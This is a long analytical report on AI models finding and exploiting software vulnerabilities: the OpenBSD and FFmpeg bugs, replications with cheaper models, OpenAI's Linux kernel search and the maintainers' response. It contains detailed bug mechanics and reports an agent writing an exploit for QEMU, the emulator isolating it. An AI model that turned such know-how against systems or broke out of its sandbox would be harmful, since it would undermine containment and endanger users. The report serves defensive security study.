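A reviewer could easily miss this bug, because the comparison is right for every number that a real connection produces. In 2019, Check Point Research published a different flaw in the same function, which let an attacker slow the machine down by making the list of holes very long. Coverage would not have led a fuzzer to the bug either, because ordinary traffic makes the kernel both delete and add holes. A fuzzer soon covers both pieces of code and gets no further signal as it approaches the few values that trigger both at once.

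### Slice 65,535 in FFmpeg

The FFmpeg bug is in the decoder for H.264, one of the most common video formats. H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into one or more slices. When the decoder smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighbouring block, but only if both are in the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of each block's slice number.

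Until FFmpeg assigns a block to a slice, the block's entry in the table holds a marker that means "no slice". FFmpeg writes this marker by setting every byte of the table to 255, which makes each 16-bit entry 65,535. But FFmpeg counts slices with a 32-bit number and doesn't cap the count. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last slice has the same number as the marker, 65,535.

The table also has padding for positions outside the frame, which are never assigned to a slice. When the decoder processes a block of slice 65,535 at the edge of the frame, it compares the block's slice number with the padding, which also holds 65,535. It therefore treats the nonexistent neighbour as part of the same slice and writes outside its memory. As with SQLite's column number of −1, the code doesn't distinguish a sentinel from ordinary values.

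The marker dates from 2003, when developers added the H.264 decoder. In 2008, FFmpeg change *r15736* raised the marker's value from 255 to 65,535, far beyond the number of slices in any normal frame. Carlini and colleagues say the code became vulnerable when developers reorganised it in 2010. They don't consider the bug critical, since it lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, and they expect it to be difficult to exploit.

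According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. The line works correctly for every slice number except one, and real video has only a handful of slices per frame. A fuzzer that started from ordinary videos would have to keep adding valid slices to the same frame without reaching new code, because slice 500 runs the same code as slice 5. AFL counts repetitions, but its highest range starts at 128, so it treats 200 slices and 60,000 slices alike. It also favors small files that run quickly, and a file with 65,536 slices would be over 300 kilobytes even at five bytes per slice.

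Someone who reads the code can skip all those steps. The difficulty is noticing that three facts belong together: the table is 16-bit, the counter is 32-bit, and the marker is 65,535. A reader who connects them would ask whether the counter can reach the marker.

### What the searches cost

The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the SACK bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

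But $20,000 overstates the cost of finding this one bug, because the other runs produced several dozen more findings. If there were 36 others, the average cost would be about $540 per finding, not counting the time people spent checking the reports. That average is a poor estimate of the cost of finding a serious bug, since the SACK bug was the most critical of the findings. Carlini's team does not report how many of the thousand runs examined the TCP code or how many of those found the bug, so the chance of success cannot be estimated.

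The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It also found bugs in the code for H.264 and two newer video formats, H.265 and AV1. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of these bugs by the time Anthropic published its results.

### How Provos found his own bug

In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (2026), Niels Provos, who committed OpenBSD's SACK code in November 1998, describes trying to repeat the OpenBSD discovery with models that anyone could buy access to. His scaffold, IronCurtain, divides an investigation among specialised agents, which form hypotheses, write test programs and check the results. An orchestrator chooses which agent runs next. It never reads the source code and relies on a journal that the agents can add to but not edit. Each agent starts with an empty context and learns about earlier work from files on disk.

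Provos ran an early version of this scaffold on the old SACK code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the analyst. The container could not start an OpenBSD virtual machine, so the agent only read the code, and it identified the bug but did not prove it.

He then left the scaffold and used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with what he calls "some manual steering". The model wrote a small fuzzer that ran just the one function and tried the possible inputs in order. Within seconds, it found that only two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion triggered the bug. Opus 4.6 then wrote a program that tested the result on a complete OpenBSD system in a virtual machine, and the kernel crashed.

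Random guessing would hit one of two values in 4.3 billion about once every 2.1 billion tries, which would take about 50 days on average at 500 runs per second. Provos's fuzzer was much faster because it did not have to run the rest of the kernel. But someone first had to identify the function to test. Provos and the model's earlier analysis had both done so by reading the code, and fuzzing then found the exact values.

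According to Provos, an investigation of a medium-sized program uses about 10 million tokens and costs roughly $30 with Sonnet or $150 with Opus. GLM 5.1, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, used 27 million tokens on average but cost about as much as Sonnet. These figures are the price of one run, whether or not it finds anything, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's $20,000. Provos does not report how many runs a typical discovery takes or what the OpenBSD work cost in total.

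Provos also used fewer models in the replication than he later suggested. In *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026), he writes that he reproduced the result with Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1. In his original account, he used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 for the OpenBSD work, GLM 5.1 to search a different library, and Opus 4.7 to help assess how serious the bug in that library was.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

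Provos concludes that finding vulnerabilities is "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". His OpenBSD result is weak evidence for this. Opus 4.6 could not have memorised the bug, because it came out before OpenBSD published its fix, but Provos was steering the model and had read an explanation of the bug. He knew that the code contained a bug, which feature it affected and how it worked. Risky Business' *Mythos smythos! How to find 0day with lesser models* (2026), an interview with Provos, explains that he became interested after hearing that one of the bugs was in his own code.

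This knowledge helps even if the prompt contains no hints. When the first attempt ended without a proof of concept, Provos knew that the scaffold was inadequate, so he improved it and continued. Someone without his knowledge would have had an unproven report, perhaps one of many, and might reasonably have abandoned it.

A test on FFmpeg also relied on knowing about the bug in advance. *FFmpeg H.264 decoder slice_table sentinel collision* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the compiled program, without its source code, with a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in machine code. The first attempt did not connect the slice counter, the table and the marker, and only someone who already knew about the bug could tell that the tool's rules had missed it. After the tool's author refined the rules, a second attempt found the bug for under $12, but rated it only as plausible and did not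 trigger it.

Fort tested the claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by giving small, cheap models only the function that contained the bug. All eight models found the FreeBSD overflow that Mythos Preview had discovered, but only one fully explained the OpenBSD bug. Fort works for AISLE, the security company whose system found the OpenSSL bugs, and argues that a company's advantage comes from the system around the model. On this view, it is better to run cheap models on all of the code than an expensive one on a few promising parts.

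A hint in the prompt made Fort's OpenBSD test easier. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, points out that the prompt told the models to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around, which is the hardest part of the bug to notice. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the same function without the hint, eight times each. The models often noticed the missing check and the null pointer, but mentioned the wrap-around in only four of the 40 runs. In one of those four, the model described the problem and then concluded that the code was safe.

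Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave the models the whole file, as Anthropic had done. No model fully explained the bug in any of 40 runs, and Opus 4.6 did not even name the right function as a suspect.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports a much better result for Opus 4.6. Vidoc's scaffold had the model divide the file into parts, then started a separate agent for each. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, for less than $30 per file, while GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models made only partial progress on the FFmpeg bug.

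*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) reports the least encouraging result. Three models were given the right file and read-only tools, and each made three attempts at each bug. All nine attempts at the OpenBSD bug failed, as did all nine at the FFmpeg bug, usually because the model settled too early on another plausible flaw in the same file. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes. The model that the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7 has the identifier of a version from May 2025, so newer models might do better. Nine attempts are also too few to rule out a modest success rate. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, all nine would fail 39% of the time.

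| Test | What the models received | Runs that found the OpenBSD bug |
|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function and a hint about wrap-around | 1 of 8 (one run per model) |
| Semgrep | The function | 3 of 40, leaving out the one that called the code safe |
| Vidoc Security | The file, which the model divided into parts | Opus 4.6: 3 of 3; GPT-5.4: 0 of 3 |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 0 of 40 |
| David and Gervais | The whole file | 0 of 9 |

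Opus 4.6 failed when given the whole file and succeeded when a scaffold divided the file up, which is good evidence that the scaffold matters. But part of the difference may come from the grading. Vidoc counted a run as a success if it reached the same root cause, while Semgrep required the model to explain the missing check, the wrap-around and the null pointer. When Semgrep gave Opus 4.6 only the function, the model explained all three in one run and two of them in the other seven. Vidoc might have accepted some of those seven.

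Vidoc's results are also evidence that the model matters, since GPT-5.4 failed with the scaffold that worked for Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models in the same scaffold. Provos concedes that the quality of the model limits what a scaffold can achieve, and a small version of the open model Qwen 3.5 could not run his workflow.

Fort's proposal to use many cheap models depends on how often they raise false alarms. At Semgrep's rate of three successes in 40 runs, 39 runs on the right function would give a 95% chance of finding the OpenBSD bug. But nobody knows the right function in advance, so a search would need 39 runs on every function, and someone would have to sort through all the reports. Fort also gave six models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. Only one model recognised the code as safe all three times, and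 three models reported a vulnerability every time. Fort sees this as another argument for the scaffold, which has to catch such mistakes.

None of these tests gave an older model a thousand runs in Anthropic's scaffold, which would be the most direct comparison. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) observes that the makers of systems such as Big Sleep credit much of the systems' success to the scaffold without measuring its contribution.

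*MetaVul* (2026) used a model to improve a scaffold for recognising vulnerable functions, and the improved versions also helped models not involved in the tuning. By contrast, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that in ordinary programming tasks, the choice of scaffold changed a model's success rate by at most eight percentage points, though it changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

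Finding unknown bugs is a fairer test than replicating known discoveries. After improving IronCurtain on the OpenBSD bug, Provos used it to find new vulnerabilities in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old integer error without human guidance and confirmed it with a sanitizer. This result supports his claim much better than the OpenBSD work does, but outsiders could not check it because he withheld the projects' names while their developers prepared fixes.

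AISLE's results are mixed. Its *System Over Model* reports that small models found the FreeBSD overflow again while searching an entire codebase, but for OpenBSD it mentions only "bug candidates". AISLE did better on the download tool curl. Mythos Preview found one vulnerability there in May 2026, and after curl's developers had fixed it, AISLE's system found six more, as Fort points out in a reply to the essay on Mythos. A well-built system can therefore find bugs that a stronger model in a different set-up has missed. But AISLE had been scanning curl since mid-2025, and we don't know what each search cost, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the scaffold rather than from experience or extra attempts.

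## OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In October 2026, OpenAI spent $1.21 million on a single search of the Linux kernel. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD had cost under $20,000. OpenAI's agents found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights, and they wrote a working exploit for each. The system also tested how serious each bug was and drafted patches.

### What the kernel has to assume

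A program uses system calls to have the kernel do things such as open a file or send a message over a network. Each call passes numbers, option flags and often pointers to the program's memory. An attacker may control any of these values, or the contents of a network packet or disk image, so the kernel has to check each one before relying on it. Many bugs at the kernel boundary come from wrong assumptions about data length, object ownership, the caller's permissions or the timing of events.

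CVE-2026-4747, the 17-year-old overflow that Claude Mythos Preview found in FreeBSD, is in the kernel's server for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. While checking a client's credentials, the server rebuilt the message header in a 128-byte array on the stack. Fixed fields took up 32 bytes, which left 96 for the credentials. The code checked the length of the credentials only against the protocol's maximum of 400 bytes, so the longest credentials would run 304 bytes past the end of the array. The check looks sensible by itself, and a reader notices the mistake only by comparing the limit with the remaining space. Carlini and colleagues report that the model's exploit gave full control of the server to someone who had not logged in.

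Linux's NFS server contained a similar mistake for 23 years. It kept copies of some replies in a 112-byte buffer, but a reply that refused a file lock could include a long name chosen by another client and reach 1,056 bytes. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) describes how Carlini found this bug with Anthropic's coding agent. The overflow depends on what two clients do, so examining one client's messages would not reveal it.

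Ownership is harder to check than length because the code that uses and frees an object may be spread over many functions. In ksmbd, a logoff on one connection freed a user record that another connection was still using.

Permission checks can be missing or in the wrong place. Many Linux systems also let an ordinary user create a user namespace, an isolated environment in which that user counts as an administrator. The user can then reach kernel code whose developers expected only trusted callers, such as the code with the ipset bug. Some flaws of this kind involve no illegal memory access. Techzine describes Copy Fail, a 2026 vulnerability in the kernel's cryptographic code, as a logic flaw. It lets an attacker break out of a container, an isolated environment in which many cloud services run.

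A program can get past an otherwise correct check by changing the data after the kernel checks it. Suppose a program gives the kernel a pointer to a message that starts with its own length. The kernel reads the length, accepts it, and reads it again when it copies the message. Between the two reads, another thread of the program can change the length from 50 to 5,000. The kernel should copy the length once and use only that copy. Kernel programmers know this rule well, but the two reads may be in different functions, and each looks harmless by itself.

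### How Syzkaller tests system calls

Random bytes make poor system calls because the arguments have to fit together and many calls work only on something that an earlier call created. Syzkaller, the fuzzer behind Google's syzbot, therefore starts from descriptions of the calls, which people write in a small language made for the purpose. Each description lists the types of the call's arguments, such as a number within a range, a set of flags, or the length of another argument, and the resources the call produces or uses. For example, opening a file produces a file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file, and reading the file requires one.

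Syzkaller uses the descriptions to build short programs of several calls, passing the result of one call to the next. It runs these programs in virtual machines and keeps the ones that reach new kernel code. It then mutates them by adding or removing calls or changing arguments. To expose timing errors, it runs some calls at the same time on different threads. When KASAN or another checker detects a failure, Syzkaller replays recent programs to find the one that caused it, then shrinks that program.

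Tracking resources greatly reduces the search. Suppose a kernel has 400 system calls and a bug requires three particular calls in order. There are 400³ = 64 million sequences of three calls, ignoring their arguments. If the second and third calls must use an object created by the first, and only 20 calls accept such an object, 400 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 sequences remain.

A fuzzer can also target specific code. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce known kernel bugs, explains that a directed fuzzer measures how close each run comes to the code that a security patch changed, and uses this distance to choose the next inputs. SyzDirect, the leading fuzzer for reproducing known Linux bugs, works this way.

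Syzkaller is poor at testing calls that nobody has described. Its descriptions cover the form of the data but not the assumptions in the code that handles it. For example, a description might include the 400-byte limit on credentials but not the fact that the server has only 96 bytes for them. An agent that reads the code can compare the two numbers, then work out which calls lead to the faulty line or which two events have to overlap. But each attempt by an agent is slow and expensive compared with a Syzkaller run, so the agent has to choose its attempts well.

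### From 40 million lines to 948 flaws

The first stage of OpenAI's system chose which code to search. The kernel has about 40 million lines, and according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), scout agents narrowed the search to 2.8 million of them, or 7%. Anthropic's ranking of files had the same purpose. The whole process cost about 43 cents per selected line, so searching the entire kernel at that rate would cost about $17 million. The scouts presumably left out the less promising code, so the extra spending would probably have yielded fewer bugs per dollar. Still, the later stages had little chance of finding a bug in the other 93%.

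Analyst agents then read the selected code and flagged suspicious logic. They produced 2,308 candidates, or about one for every 1,200 lines.

In the third stage, validation, agents started isolated virtual machines and tried to trigger each suspected bug (Leong, 2026, *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*). They reproduced 1,724 of the candidates, or 75%. By comparison, most of the reports Heelan got from o3, which could not test them, were false. The other 584 candidates may include real bugs that the agents failed to trigger.

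OpenNET reports that one agent's attempts to exploit a kernel bug kept crashing the test system. The agent traced the crashes to a bug in QEMU, the emulator that ran the virtual machine, and included that bug in its report. At the next stage, an agent wrote an exploit for QEMU. QEMU helped isolate the agents, so a search like this needs another layer of isolation around its virtual machines.

The fourth stage assessed exploitability. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the agents wrote 1,169 working exploits for privilege escalation and 291 proofs of concept that leaked information. A working exploit is much better evidence of severity than a crash report. It also provides a clear oracle, since a program can check whether a process that started with ordinary rights ended with root rights. This oracle works for logic bugs as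 well as memory errors. But a failed attempt doesn't prove a bug is harmless, because a better agent, or one with a larger budget, might have succeeded.

Several exploits can reach the same flaw by different routes, so OpenAI looked for variants among the exploits and examined which fixes they needed. This reduced the 1,169 exploits to 948 distinct flaws. Counting every exploit as a separate flaw would have made the total 23% too high. Comparing fixes is a sound approach, similar to the one Klees and colleagues used for the cxxfilt crashes, but developers may disagree about whether two related mistakes need one fix or two, so the exact total depends partly on judgement.

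In the last stage, agents generated patches for the 948 flaws. OpenNET reports that a person checked every exploit and patch, while Radar Digital says researchers review the results before sending them to Linux's maintainers. This review can catch patches that only hide a mistake, as in the pjsip example.

The cost of finding "a bug" depends on which stage one counts:

| What one counts | Number | Total cost divided by number |
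|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 2,308 | $525 |
| Reproduced vulnerabilities | 1,724 | $703 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 | $1,037 |
| Distinct privilege-escalation flaws | 948 | $1,279 |

The share of reproduced bugs that were exploitable may be higher than 55% (948 of 1,724), because OpenAI removed duplicates from the 948 exploits but the 1,724 bugs may still include some.

### How OpenAI set up the test machines

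The test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its usual protections switched on. One of these, KASLR, loads the kernel at an unpredictable address. SMEP, a processor feature, stops the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory, and SMAP, another processor feature, stops it from accessing that memory except during deliberate copies. A fourth protection, hardened usercopy, checks that such a copy stays within the intended kernel object. OpenAI did not weaken the machines for the test, so similar machines in everyday use were probably vulnerable too.

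Far fewer exploits worked under stricter settings. OpenAI also tested exploits in the environment of kernelCTF, a Google competition, which exposes less of the kernel to attack. According to OpenNET, 21 exploits for privilege escalation and 25 for information leaks worked there. If OpenAI tried an exploit for each of the 948 flaws, only about 2% escalated privileges. Still, 21 is a large number for one system, since kernelCTF's competitors had demonstrated only 26 privilege escalations in all of 2026.

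OpenAI examined a sample of the exploits and identified at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted, but it withheld the details. By contrast, the agents in Heelan's QuickJS experiment relied on known gaps in the protections.

### The July and October runs

In an earlier run in July 2026, OpenAI found and exploited 166 distinct privilege-escalation flaws with its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The run cost $513,690, or about $3,090 per flaw, which is 2.4 times the October run's cost of $1,279 per flaw.

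The October run found 5.7 times as many flaws as July's but cost 2.4 times as much. At October's average cost per flaw, July's budget would have paid for about 400 flaws. By that estimate, greater efficiency accounts for roughly 235 of the 782 additional flaws, and the larger budget accounts for the other 545 or so. This calculation assumes that each flaw costs the same to find, but it may understate the improvement. A search usually finds the easiest bugs first, so a smaller October run might have cost less per flaw. Linux's developers had also spent three more months fixing bugs by then.

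The cause of the improvement is less clear. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names the October model as GPT-6 Cyber, whereas OpenNET credits GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. If OpenAI also improved the scaffold between the two runs, the new model accounts for only part of the improvement. The dispute over the OpenBSD bug raised the same problem.

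OpenNET compares the cost of $1,279 with the $20,000 to $70,000 that contests such as Pwn2Own pay for one exploit of this kind. But a prize has to reward skilled people for work that often fails, and it includes their profit. OpenAI's figure covers only the use of the model at its public price, not the cost of the staff who built the system and reviewed its results.

### How many flaws have fixes

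OpenAI's November 4 report, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, emphasises that Linux's maintainers were moving quickly. By the end of the ten days of search and analysis, Linux included fixes for 61 of the flaws. Developers were preparing patches for another 43 and discussing 299 in public. The remaining 545, or 57%, had not been fixed and were not being patched or publicly discussed.

These figures include work that Linux's developers had done independently of OpenAI, so others had evidently found some of the same flaws. OpenAI had sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most critical. It planned to handle the rest with its partners in Patch the Planet, a programme for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes other work in the programme, including a Trail of Bits system that searches for variants of old CVEs, much as AFuzz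 does.

Before OpenAI's report, Linux's developers were already fixing far more vulnerabilities than they used to. The Russian-language article *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) reports figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains Linux's stable versions. Versions 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 CVEs each, version 7.0 fixed more than 1,000, and version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. OpenAI's 948 flaws would have been nearly two releases' worth of fixes at the old rate.

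OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai all added to the total. TechSpot (2026) reports that Z.ai's model GLM-5.3 helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including Linux.

Kroah-Hartman's graph counts vulnerabilities that developers fixed, many of them in old code, so the rise does not mean that each new version of Linux is more dangerous than the last. Linux's developers also err on the side of assigning CVEs, so the list includes many bugs of little practical importance. *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) sorted 481 of them by severity and by how exposed real systems were. None justified an emergency patch for users in general, but a few were urgent for particular systems, such as servers that use one of AMD's security features to run untrusted customers' virtual machines. This is reassuring, although the ipset case shows that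 a serious bug can have a mild description.

### How the maintainers responded

In 2025, false reports were the more obvious problem. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Kroah-Hartman counted about one report a week made up by AI and called that "not bad overall". By autumn 2026, the main problem was the number of real bugs. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed".

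Patches add work because another developer has to review them. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel developer at Arm, who stopped reviewing most code outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated patches had gone from appearing weekly to making up half of what he saw in review. A system that drafts a patch for every bug therefore saves maintainers less work than it might seem.

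Companies that distribute Linux have to move faster too. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, switched to updating its stable releases every two weeks, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Kroah-Hartman responded to a series of AI-found bug reports about one driver, vme_user, by removing the driver from the kernel. Removing code is reasonable when few people use it, but it won't work for the file system or the network code.

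The maintainers also rewrote their rules for security reports. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explains the version that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, accepted in late 2026. New reporters must send one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before they send more, which would rule out sending 948 reports at once. They also have seven days to answer the maintainers' questions, or the maintainers will probably drop the report.

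The rules still treat bugs found with AI as public from the start. The reporter posts the fix on the developers' mailing lists, without explaining how an attacker could exploit the bug, and sends the reproducer (the code that triggers it) to the maintainers privately. Under the older practice of an embargo, developers kept a bug secret until a fix was ready. The new rules are based on the assumption that several researchers using AI tend to find the same bug within a day, so secrecy mainly delays the fix. Public fixes also go through automated tests that private ones skip.

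The main objection is that attackers can use a published fix to find the bug. Mythos Preview has already turned a known bug, the one in ipset, into root access, so withholding the reproducer offers limited protection. But waiting is also risky. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman gives the average time that attackers take to exploit a vulnerability as 63 days in 2018, five days in 2024 and minus seven days in 2026. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch came out. If that average is even roughly right for Linux, the maintainers have good reason to publish fixes quickly rather than keep them secret.

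There were some signs of relief by November. Torvalds said the lead developer of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small sandboxed programs, had claimed that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point yet. His comments came only days after OpenAI's announcement, when hundreds of the flaws it had found were still unfixed.

### Chains of flaws and layered defences

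An attacker can exploit any of the 948 flaws OpenAI found only if they can already run a program on the machine. That program might be a malicious download on a personal laptop. On a shared server, the attacker could be another customer or an outsider who has broken into a poorly protected application. Local privilege escalation is therefore often the second step of an attack, and the machine's other defences can still prevent the first.

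The kernel's protections are meant to stop an attacker who has only one bug, so an attacker may have to combine several. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws into a working local exploit. People have found such combinations too. Dirty Frag, another 2026 attack that Techzine describes, used two vulnerabilities in network and memory code. A flaw that looks minor by itself, such as one of the 291 information leaks OpenAI found, may therefore deserve a quick fix.

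Mythos Preview did much worse against Linux over a network. It found several memory errors that a remote attacker could trigger, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand runs. Carlini's team attributes this to the kernel's layered defences. A remote attacker also cannot run chosen programs on the machine and observe the results, as a local one can. The remote exploit for FreeBSD had one fewer layer to bypass, because the compiler's usual protection did not cover the array that overflowed.

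Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that impose a hard barrier from those that mainly make an attack tedious. Suppose an attacker must get past three layers and has a 10% chance at each, independently of the others. One attempt succeeds with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. A person might give up long before the thousandth attempt, but an agent that made a thousand attempts would have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If one layer can't be passed at all, the chance is zero however many attempts the agent makes.

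Removing access to unneeded parts of the kernel comes close to a hard barrier, because an attacker can't use a flaw in code they can't reach. The low number of successes in kernelCTF's environment supports this approach. The result for remote attacks is less dependable because it comes from one model in April 2026, and OpenNET has since reported a remotely exploitable vulnerability in Linux's TCP code. OpenAI's two runs counted local privilege escalations, so they don't show whether newer models can get past the defences that stopped Mythos Preview.

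## How large the gains are and how findings are checked

OpenAI's two searches of Linux can't show how much of the improvement between them came from the model. Measuring that requires changing only the model while keeping the task and the scaffold fixed. Anthropic ran two such tests on Claude Mythos Preview. It crashed a little over twice as many programs as earlier models did, but produced about 90 times as many working exploits.

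### Changing only the model

Carlini and colleagues tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could write working exploits for vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mozilla fixed all of these vulnerabilities in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards an exploit. The exploits ran in a JavaScript shell, which contains the engine but not the rest of the browser, so a real attacker would still have to get past Firefox's other defences. Both models started from known bugs, so the test did not measure how well they find new ones.

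The crash test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. The team ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier severity scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over which code the program runs next (tier 5).

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 250–275 | 1 | 0 |
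| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 250–275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

The two older models each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 runs and tier 2 in about 100, so each crashed the program in just under 4% of runs, compared with about 9% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also reached tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs. Several entry points may lead to the same faulty line, so the table counts crashes rather than distinct bugs.

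The company that sells the models ran both tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from AISI, also reports an improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview continued an existing trend on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a target system to retrieve hidden text. The improvement was larger in simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model must get through several machines in sequence.

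Mythos Preview completely took over one of these networks, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. If only two models had been compared, this difference could be luck. When two equally good models make ten attempts each and succeed three times in total, all three successes go to a particular one of them about 10% of the time. Luck is less likely here because all the other models failed. However, these networks test how well a model carries out an attack, which only partly overlaps with the skill of finding unknown bugs in source code.

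In CyberGym, another widely quoted benchmark, a model is given descriptions of 1,507 past vulnerabilities. For each, it must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one. Opus 4.6 scored 74%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suspects in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that CyberGym can no longer distinguish between the best models. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to use, and the instructions don't make it clear that only the described bug counts. When any crash counts, Anthropic's leading models succeed over 95% of the time.

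Models still differ on harder tests. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the company Irregular, requires a model to complete an entire attack. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, in 36.7%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed every attempt. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 likewise places it far ahead of Opus 4.8 and only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

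### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The review also gives two reasons why some people saw no difference between those two models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, before Anthropic gave a much stronger version to selected organisations in April. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became clear on newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for 41 serious V8 vulnerabilities.

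Nearly all of these benchmarks measure exploitation. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding bugs in source code that was still hard enough to test the best models, so it looked at real disclosures and counted the high and critical vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May.

That rise coincides with Mythos Preview, but also with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had paid for as many runs. AISLE's results with small models and Provos's replication of the OpenBSD discovery support this possibility. Epoch AI therefore considers Mythos Preview a clear leap in the ability to exploit bugs, but is uncertain about the gain in finding them. It suspects that the model's advantage in finding bugs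 is mainly that it produces fewer false reports and is better at identifying which bugs matter.

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is some evidence against the sceptical reading, because every model had the same number of runs. The results suggest that the gain in discovery is real but much smaller than the gain in exploitation. However, the cost of a run can differ between models, so a cheaper model could have had more attempts for the same money.

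### How often the reports are right

Anthropic sent Mozilla reports of 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all 112 were real. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to AddressSanitizer. With a sample of this size, the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 2.6% (at 95% confidence), but even that would be very low for any method of finding bugs.

Mythos Preview did much worse on curl. It reported five vulnerabilities there, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more or better bugs than the AI tools that had already searched the code. Yet the maintainers thought it raised few false alarms.

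These two opinions are compatible, because the share of false reports depends on how many real bugs are left in the program as well as on the model. Suppose an agent examines 400 harmless oddities in a program and wrongly reports 1% of them, which makes four false reports. If the program also has 100 real bugs and the agent reports them all, 96% of its reports are right. If earlier tools have already removed 99 of those bugs, the agent makes one correct report and the same four false ones, so only 20% of its reports are right.

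A bug's severity is harder to check than whether it causes a crash. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with 89% of the Mythos Preview severity ratings they reviewed. Carlini's team calculated that if this accuracy held for the remaining findings, those would include over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities.

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study by the security company Echo that gives a reason for caution. Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on three widely used projects, with the same scaffold and checks. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and findings in code that no attacker could reach, 121 distinct issues remained. The models had rated 55 of these as high or critical, but automated tests confirmed that severity for only 31.

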